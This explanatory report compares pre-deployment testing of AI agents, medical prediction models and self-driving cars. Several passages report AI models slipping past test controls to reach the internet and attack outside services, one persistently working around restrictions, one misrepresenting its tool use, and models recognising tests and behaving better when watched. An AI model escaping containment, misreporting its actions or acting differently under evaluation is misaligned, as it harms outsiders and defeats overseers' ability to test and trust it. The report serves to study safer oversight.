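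Anthropic found three of these cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. For about seven months, Anthropic did not know that the January test had affected an outsider, and its records would have counted the test as harmless.

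OpenAI had a similar failure in July. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason for caution, which is early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

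*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a second pause in September. On September 20, an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job two and a half hours after that. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

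OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the rules that followed. Frontier models now train without a live internet connection, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to get through the barriers so that staff can repair the weak points. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also use a central control to cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. This works regardless of what code an individual researcher has written, and output also stops if the central control fails.

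The 35 seconds and the two and a half hours measure different things. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, while in September most of the time passed after a person had begun looking at the problem. The automatic stop is therefore probably the more valuable change, at least for failures that the monitoring can detect. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) described a more general version, in which an alert that staff can't resolve within 30 minutes triggers a pause.

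OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling research more tightly than its public products. Models in development may not have finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, as when 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves too many actions for people to check each one. For these reasons, a model can pose more risk before release than after.

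OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, also proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error phase of training. Ideally this would be a safety case of the kind that California requires for self-driving cars. In California the company must convince a regulator before it can proceed, while at OpenAI an internal advisory group may review the decision, overseen by a board committee.

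### Staff use is already deployment

Each employee who uses a model inside the company gives it far more access than an ordinary customer could, so this stage is less cautious than the small number of users suggests. At OpenAI, a model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. Such a model could affect customers who cannot yet use it, by leaking confidential data or introducing a fault into software they depend on.

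In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through use inside the company than through use by customers. The report also describes a review that a model must pass before staff can use it.

Like any short test, such a review can miss behaviour that takes longer to appear. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a new 24-hour review before staff could use it widely as an agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use, because a day was too short to test long-running tasks across a network. OpenAI has described a similarly persistent model, which often kept looking for a way around a restriction when earlier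 models would have stopped and returned to the user.

Internal use is good at revealing failures if someone monitors it, and it should come with safeguards that match the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this principle to models at its highest risk level, "Critical", which must have safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release them. Below that level, the framework mainly restricts deployment.

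### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) is broader and covers research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A laboratory can therefore build a prototype without meeting the rules for a finished product, which is reasonable as long as the prototype stays there.

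The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. It is debatable whether this definition includes a simulated test that reaches the live internet.

A company could argue that it does not, because the tester intended everything to happen in a simulation and attacking strangers was no part of the system's intended purpose. On this reading, a developer who openly plans a trial among the public has duties under the Act, while one whose system breaks into a stranger's computer during a laboratory test may have none. That would be perverse, since the second developer has exposed people to risk with less preparation.

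The opposite reading depends on where the agent acted. If it used real accounts and reached real systems, the conditions were real, whatever the tester had planned. This argument is stronger when the tester deliberately connected the agent to the internet than when a barrier failed. A regulator could also use Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks from *developing* them as well as from selling them. It is less clear how far that duty extends to a separate research model that the company never intends to sell, like the one mainly responsible for OpenAI's July incident.

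Staff use raises the same difficulty. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, suggests that a company's duties for its own model do not apply when it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. Using an agent to write the company's commercial software would probably not meet the first condition.

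Even if the Act exempts a test, other laws still apply, including those against breaking into computers. These laws give people harmed by a test some recourse afterwards, but they do not require anyone to check the test beforehand.

### What medicine asks of a trial

Medicine addressed the same problem earlier. Trials begin with ethics review and informed consent, and patients may withdraw at any time. Larger or riskier trials often also have a data monitoring board, independent of the investigators, that reviews results as they accumulate, often while doctors and patients don't know who is receiving which treatment. If the results look bad, the board recommends stopping the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision, but the ethics committee can suspend its approval and the regulator can halt the study.

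The investigators usually write down in advance what would make them stop the trial. Suppose they could accept serious injury in 1% of patients but not in 10%. They might agree to stop if three of the first 50 patients are seriously injured. This rule has only a 1.4% chance of stopping the trial by mistake if the true rate is 1%, and an 89% chance of stopping it if the true rate is 10%. Fixing the number beforehand matters because people who have invested years in a trial can easily dismiss the third injury as bad luck.

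A test should presumably stop after one attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. If AISI had checked each run before starting the next, and the runs had been independent, it would have had a 90% chance of stopping the test within the first ten runs. Checking would have slowed the work, but software could do much of the checking. OpenAI's automatic halt is a stopping rule of this kind. According to Fortune, Anthropic has a similar tool that ends a task if the model appears to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment.

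Outside review of AI companies is weaker than oversight by the independent board. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from the company's own report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. Still, these reviewers saw a finished account, whereas a monitoring board sees the data while a trial is running, when stopping it can still protect people.

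### Consent from people who never joined

Informed consent protects the people in a medical trial, but they cannot accept risks on behalf of others, and it has been harder to decide what researchers owe to those outsiders. In 2017 an American ethics panel considered whether scientists could deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus to help develop a vaccine. It advised against this for the time being, partly because volunteers might infect their sexual partners, and a pregnant partner's fetus could be badly harmed.

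The AI Act has a similar gap. Its rules on real-world testing of high-risk systems generally require informed consent from test subjects, but it defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. A pedestrian near a test car, or a maintainer whom an agent tries to deceive, does not obviously qualify.

Asking every pedestrian for consent would be impossible, since a test car passes thousands of them in a day. American rules for emergency medicine suggest an alternative. In narrow circumstances, researchers may treat unconscious patients without consent, but they must first consult the community where the trial will run and announce their plans publicly, and an independent committee must monitor the results. A city could require the same of a company that wants to test cars on its streets. A state permit is a weaker form of collective consent, because people living near the test routes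 may have had little say in it.

Getting consent from individual software maintainers is quite feasible. A tester can recruit maintainers who agree to take part, or copy real projects onto a closed network, and forbid the model from contacting anyone else. Security researchers already work this way when a company publishes a list of the systems that outsiders may attack. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify users the model had contacted, but by then they could no longer refuse.

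Consent would make some tests less informative, because a maintainer who expects a fake request that afternoon will be harder to deceive. Testers could reduce the problem by asking people to agree to be approached at some unspecified time in the coming year, much as employers warn staff that they may receive fake phishing emails.

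## Running the system on live cases without letting it act

A model whose output nobody sees can do very little harm to patients or outsiders. Hospitals rely on this in silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that hospitals use these trials too little.

Engineers connect the model to the hospital's live data, so it receives each scan or blood test when it would in real use, with the same delays and gaps. They record the model's output but hide it from the people treating the patient. They fix the score above which the model would raise an alarm before any results come in, because someone who sets it afterwards can pick whichever score makes the model look best. They then compare the model's output with what was actually wrong with each patient, which may take months to find out.

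The Toronto kidney model went through these steps between August and December 2020. Doctors treated the infants as usual while a separate research team ran the model on ultrasound images from each clinic visit. Kwong and colleagues had used earlier data to set the model's threshold, aiming to catch 90% of obstructed kidneys. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it.

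At that threshold, the model classified all 523 kidneys in the trial as obstructed, but 387 of them were not. If doctors had relied on it, many infants might have had needless tests involving catheters and radioactive tracers. Saving the new images in the old file format raised the model's score from 0.50 to about 0.85. The new patients were also younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

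The researchers had already used the trial data to work out how to fix the model, so they could not also use it to show that the fix worked. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, where it scored 0.91. It also detected more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group they checked, including each sex and each type of ultrasound machine.

### Finding out what was true

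Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that surgery is an imperfect measure of obstruction because it depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. If surgeons operate too readily, a model that matches their decisions will still get a perfect score.

Many silent trials have a weaker standard of truth than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, in Nature Health, searched for trials published between 2015 and 2025 and identified 891 articles, 75 of which met its criteria. Nearly all the trials reported accuracy statistics. Far fewer checked the model's output against a clinical truth established on the spot, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The trials also reported relatively little about how staff would work with the software.

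Silent trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). McCradden, who co-wrote the review, would like the trials to be mandatory. That seems sensible because many devices reach the American market with no reported study, but the requirement would achieve much less if a hospital could meet it by reporting only accuracy.

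Patient records can make a correct warning look like a false alarm. Suppose a model warns that a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate, and a nurse who cannot see the warning notices the same signs and steps in. The child recovers, so the predicted deterioration never appears in the records. In *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022) designed a six-month trial around this problem for a 42-bed children's intensive care unit.

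They planned to have medical trainees assess up to 1,200 patients in person. A trainee would scan a code at the bedside, enter an estimate of the child's risk, see the model's prediction, and then make a second estimate, so that the researchers could see how much the prediction had swayed the trainee. The trainees would not be responsible for any patient's care while taking part, so the predictions would not affect treatment. Their assessments are a much better source of truth than billing records, but collecting them takes a lot of skilled labour, and the trainees can be wrong too.

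### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly start using such tools without validating them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

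In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Epic had reported a score between 0.76 and 0.83, on the same scale as the kidney model. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the researchers found a score of 0.63. The model raised an alarm for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

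The gap came largely from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its model had therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised them. A warning at that point is of little use because the clinician has already ordered treatment.

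A silent trial at each hospital could have shown this before anyone switched on the alarms, because the Michigan analysis needed only the model's scores and the patients' later records. Each trial would have needed a better definition of sepsis than Epic's to avoid repeating the error. One hospital's result would not have been enough for the others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the original model, and 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing.

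Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic replied that the Michigan study had left out the tuning hospitals need to do before real use. This is a fair point about how well the model could perform, but Epic is also conceding that a hospital should not use the model without tuning it first.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system trains on its own patients. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, tested it silently for five and a half months in 2024. The model produced a new score for every adult in the hospital every 15 minutes, and no clinician saw the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that it scored 0.89 over 198,494 visits under the definition of sepsis the hospitals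 had trained it on. Under two other standard definitions it scored 0.85 and 0.94. The number of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

The trial also showed how many alarms the model would raise. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it would have flagged about 42,000 visits, or 250 a day across the nine hospitals. About 4,800 of these involved sepsis, and about 1,000 other patients developed sepsis without first reaching the threshold. The researchers chose this threshold using the trial's own data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is, though probably not by much with so many visits.

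When the model was right, it typically gave 3.4 hours' warning. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in deaths, so a silent trial of a good model may withhold a valuable benefit from its patients. The size of that benefit is hard to estimate because clinicians will have spotted many of these cases themselves. The hospitals' ethics board considered the risk minimal and waived consent.

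Wong and colleagues tested the new version at four other health systems and found it beat the original at all of them. However, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one system and 37 at another. A hospital that used another system's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, or raise far more alarms. Epic now says it advises customers to validate its models locally, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

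### When nobody reacts

A silent trial measures whether a model is right, but not whether it helps, because no one acts on the model's output. In the Mass General Brigham trial, no nurse had to respond to 250 alarms a day. In real use, staff might start ignoring the alarms, give antibiotics to patients who don't need them, or rely on the software and watch patients less closely.

Accuracy is a poor guide to these effects. Dutta and colleagues found only one study linking the Epic model to better outcomes, and it was of the original version, whose accuracy had been disappointing in Michigan. After one hospital introduced an alert based on that version, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues give reasons to doubt this result. For example, staff who were looking harder for sepsis may have found milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert saved nobody.

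A model's accuracy is harder to measure once people react to its output. The hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied were already showing staff the new model's alarms. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the standard definition of sepsis. The model could therefore help create cases that then count as correct predictions. The researchers found no change in the overall sepsis rate, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alarms and could not turn them off. The best time for a silent trial is therefore before the first version goes live.

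Driving has the same difficulty on a shorter timescale. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla said that it ran self-driving features in shadow mode on hundreds of thousands of customers' cars. This let it compare the software's choices with the drivers' and draw on billions of miles of driving. The software did not drive any of those miles, so the total is not a measure of its exposure to rare crashes.

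Suppose the software would have braked for a cyclist, but the driver changed lanes instead. The comparison is informative for about a second. After that, the car is somewhere the software would not have taken it, and nobody can observe what the cyclist or the car behind would have done if the car had braked. The disagreement also doesn't show which choice was right, since both may have been safe.

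Engineers can go further by replaying a recorded drive in a simulator and letting the software steer. Applied Intuition, a company that makes tools for this, warns that the result can become inaccurate if the software strays too far from the original drive. In the usual kind of replay, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the test car does. If the software merges into a gap, a recorded car may hit it from behind, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also hide dangerous driving. If a driver in the recording gave way to a cautious human, the road will be clear even when the software drives aggressively through the same junction.

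Replay scores are still informative on the whole. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight driving systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan against replayed traffic, while in Bench2Drive the software's actions affect what happens next. The two benchmarks ranked the systems similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. But the part of the NAVSIM score that counts collisions had a correlation of only 0.45 with driving performance, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight systems. Some very cautious systems did well in replay but lost points for driving too slowly when they had to complete a route.

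The score can also miss a failure. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built nearly identical pairs of driving plans, in which one plan went the wrong way down a lane. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction, but the original NAVSIM score hardly changed, because direction has no weight in it. After training to maximise this score, one system scored higher but drove in the correct direction less often. NAVSIM's second version penalises wrong-way driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends that developers always combine a test on recorded drives with one in which traffic responds to the system's driving.

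### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

OpenAI has developed a similar test for language models, called deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with conversations between people and a released model, with identifying details removed. They cut each one off after a message from the user, discard the old model's reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one, which no user receives. Another model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecasts they made from the simulation.

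OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 12 times. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right seven times. The simulation's forecasts of the actual rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5.

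For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Most rates had changed little, so that assumption was hard to beat. Developers most need to know about the kinds that change substantially, and the simulation did better than the assumption on eight of those eleven.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation's software and the live product, and estimate that with a perfect copy the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably fix much of this, but a developer who had relied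 on the original forecast would have badly underestimated how often the model did this.

The user never answers the new reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That may well be true of the faults they counted, which a grader can usually see in one reply, but it is less likely to be true of emotional dependence, which develops over many conversations. The old conversations also contain only what people chose to ask the old model, and a more capable one will attract new uses.

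The method also cannot find very rare faults. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites, and a developer can't safely let an unreleased agent act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the response to each action, using a copy of the original code and records of past responses. They tested this on 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to a coding agent. When a third model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the code and records, the rate was 11.6%.

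People outside the company can't easily repeat this work, because users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, instead. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with recent private data. That is accurate enough for an outsider to notice a large problem, but not to check a developer's figures closely.

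### Models that recognise a test

A sepsis model cannot behave better during a silent trial than in real use, because it receives the same data in both. Clinicians also have no reason to behave differently, as long as they don't see its scores. Language models, however, can often distinguish a trial from real use, so developers have to allow for the possibility that a model may behave better during the trial.

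Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy identified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from six sets of conventional tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a standard file name. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests.

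A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. On a standard set of programming problems, GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment, although the separate copy recognised every transcript as a test. In tests for scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, the reasoning mentioned this possibility 27% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The researchers also found that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. They may also have affected AISI's replays of the attack on the open-source project, where Claude Opus 5.5 behaved well but also recognised more often that it might be in a test.

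A simple calculation shows how badly this could distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate q when it takes a conversation to be real, and never when it takes it for a test. If it recognises a share r of the test conversations, the test will measure a rate of (1 − r)q. If it mistakes a share f of real conversations for tests, the rate after release will be (1 − f)q. The test therefore underestimates the true rate by a factor of

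(1 − f) / (1 − r)

With r at 99% and f at 5.4%, the true rate is about 95 times the measured rate. With replayed conversations, r is 5.1% and the factor is almost 1. This calculation is a worst case because it assumes that the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. But it shows that a test can sometimes arouse suspicion and still be accurate, as long as it does so about as often as real use does.

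Replay meets that condition for ordinary conversations, at least with GPT-5.2. It is less useful for the most dangerous behaviour, because ordinary users seldom give a model the chance to sabotage a laboratory or help build a weapon. A developer has to write scenarios to test for such behaviour. When the scenarios tested for scheming, GPT-5.2 recognised them as tests 99.99% of the time.

A possible compromise is to test the new model on the rare real conversations in which an earlier model went wrong. OpenAI already does this, and says that tests based on real conversations avoid the obvious clues. But these same prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in only seven of 13 cases, probably because one model's failures are a poor guide to how often the next model will fail, or in what new ways.

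## Putting a person in charge of stopping it

After a silent trial, a developer can let the system act but give someone the job of stopping it. A safety driver can brake, a doctor can overrule a diagnosis, and the user of an AI agent can refuse its request to delete a file. This lets the developer see how traffic, patients or websites respond to the system's actions, which a silent trial cannot show.

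A supervisor can protect people by stopping the system soon enough, but then nobody finds out what the system would have done next. The result is a *masked failure*, an error whose consequence nobody observes because a supervisor stepped in first.

### How a good driver hides a bad car

Suppose a self-driving car makes one error every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and its safety driver catches 99% of them. The car will then crash about once every million miles. Over 50,000 miles, California's minimum for a light vehicle, the driver will step in about five times, and there is a 95% chance of no crash at all. If the company then removes the driver, the same software will crash about once every 10,000 miles, a hundred times as often.

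The test revealed the problem, but only in the driver's interventions. A clean crash record reflects the combined performance of the driver and the software, even when the rule of three is applied to it.

In general, if the software makes dangerous errors at a rate e and the driver catches a share c of them, the crash rate during the test is e × (1 − c). Once the driver leaves, it rises to e, which is larger by a factor of

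1 / (1 − c)

That factor is 10 for a driver who catches 90% of errors and 1,000 for one who catches 99.9%. A company can't easily measure c, because misses are rare. If a driver catches all five errors in a test, c could be as low as 55%, since a driver who catches 55% of errors has a 5% chance of catching five in a row.

Better software can make this harder. Suppose engineers reduce the dangerous errors to one per 100,000 miles, and the driver, with so little to do, now catches only 90% of them. The car still crashes once in a million miles, so the test is no safer, and it is less informative because most 50,000-mile tests will now contain no dangerous error.

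Crashes that happen under supervision are a misleading sample of the crashes a car would have without it. A safety driver can often keep a car from running into something but can do little about being hit from behind, so supervision mostly prevents crashes that the software would have caused. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind, but this doesn't show that other drivers were the main danger. Supervision also occasionally causes a crash. In another of the 37 incidents, the operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

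### Replaying an intervention

Engineers can try to find out what an intervention prevented by replaying the drive in a simulator without the driver's braking or steering. They check whether the car would have hit anything, and at what speed. The answer may depend on small details, so they run many versions in which the other people on the road move slightly differently.

Volvo used a similar method after the Tempe crash to estimate what would have happened if its own emergency braking had been on. Uber had fitted its self-driving system to a Volvo and set the car to disable Volvo's automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations in how the pedestrian might have walked. In the simulations, its braking avoided hitting her in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

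These results assume perfect sensors and a pedestrian who keeps walking in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested this on a closed course with a real car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. This is stronger evidence than the simulation because the result depended on real sensors.

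An intervention is harder to reconstruct than a crash because nobody knows what would have happened without it. A pedestrian might have jumped back, or another car might have swerved. But the simulation only has to cover a few seconds, so it has less time to go wrong than a long simulated drive.

A company that sorts its interventions in this way can estimate the dangerous-error rate directly. Five such errors in 50,000 miles would mean a true rate between about one per 4,300 miles and one per 31,000 miles. That estimate is imprecise but would be enough to show that the driver should stay.

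### Counting disengagements

Until April 2026, companies testing autonomous vehicles in California had to report every *disengagement*. The California Code of Regulations section *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as any deactivation of the autonomous mode after a technical failure, or when safety required the test driver to take over at once.

In an early report, Delphi, a car-parts company, recorded 178 disengagements by its test cars in 3,125 miles, or about one every 18 miles. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* lists some of the reasons, including failure to detect a traffic light, poor lane markings and unexpected behaviour by another driver. The campaign group concluded that such cars were not ready to go without drivers, which was surely right for cars with Delphi's record.

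Comparing companies is much harder. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even though its test is safer. Busy streets also produce more disengagements than quiet ones. A company could therefore report fewer disengagements by letting its drivers wait longer, which endangers people, or by choosing easier roads, which reveals less about the system.

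California no longer requires these reports. Companies and other interested parties had told the state that the requirement could produce burdensome reports of routine deactivations unrelated to safety, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025). Companies must instead report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, which the California State Assembly describes as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis.

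The new definition should exclude many uninformative reports, but it may also exclude some of the most important ones, because software can make a deadly mistake without malfunctioning in the usual sense. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip that killed Elaine Herzberg. If an attentive driver had braked for her, the old rule would have counted that as a disengagement, but under the new one the company could argue that there was nothing to report. The new reports of hard braking might not include it either, since they cover braking in autonomous mode, and the driver would have switched that off by braking.

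### Tempe, 2018

Uber's test cars had driven the 11.2-mile loop in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. If every trip covered the whole loop, they had driven about 560,000 miles, more than ten times California's current minimum.

Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The software did not treat crossing there as something a pedestrian might intend to do. It could predict such a path only if it kept recognising the same object as a pedestrian for long enough to track its movement. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, so they had probably been compensating for this weakness for some time, though the NTSB gives no count of how often.

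On the night of March 18, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, putting Herzberg where an attentive driver would normally look |
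| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and then predicts that it will stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | The classification returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually |
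| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They also meant it to give the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began.

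After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash completely. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber had turned off Volvo's braking system because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

This left the operator as the only real protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

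The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. It also cited Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. After a new tablet made it easier to record events, the company removed the second person, which let it run more cars. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the footage unless someone reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage, and she had recently received an award for her performance. Uber could have measured how closely its operators were watching, and it already had evidence that some were not.

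The NTSB calls the distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it rarely fails. Although deliberately streaming a show is much more than a lapse of attention, the operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and each uneventful trip would have made watching seem less necessary.

### A fault that a driver would have hidden

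In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked late and ran her over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

The car stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, because its software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact and was programmed to respond by clearing the lane. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It might have gone as far as 100 feet if it had not detected a problem with its movement, caused by her body resisting the wheels. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving.

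Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A driver could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed down earlier on seeing a pedestrian stranded in the next lane.

A safety driver would probably have spared the woman the worst of her injuries, but would also have hidden the fault. After any serious collision, a safety driver keeps the car still and gets out to look, so testing never shows what the software would have done next, however many miles the car covers. Replaying the collision in a simulator without the driver's braking might also have missed the fault, because the simulation would have had to include a person trapped under the car. Engineers would have had a better chance of finding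 it by running over a dummy on a closed course, if they had thought to try it.

Keeping the drivers for longer would therefore have protected people, but it might not have made the software ready. Koopman points to a different kind of warning, the many times that Cruise's cars had already blocked streets and emergency crews. Those incidents did not reveal this fault, but they showed that the cars handled unusual situations badly. Koopman suggests they may even have contributed to the fault, because criticism of stranded cars could have led Cruise to design a car that left the lane too quickly.

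Someone still has to tell the regulator about a fault found in testing. A law firm's investigation, published by Cruise (2024), found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. The presenters planned to let a video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads until the state suspended the company's permits on October 24. Cruise later agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

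### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car. These monitors could signal the car to stop but had no brake pedal or steering wheel in front of them, so they could do less in an emergency than an ordinary safety driver.

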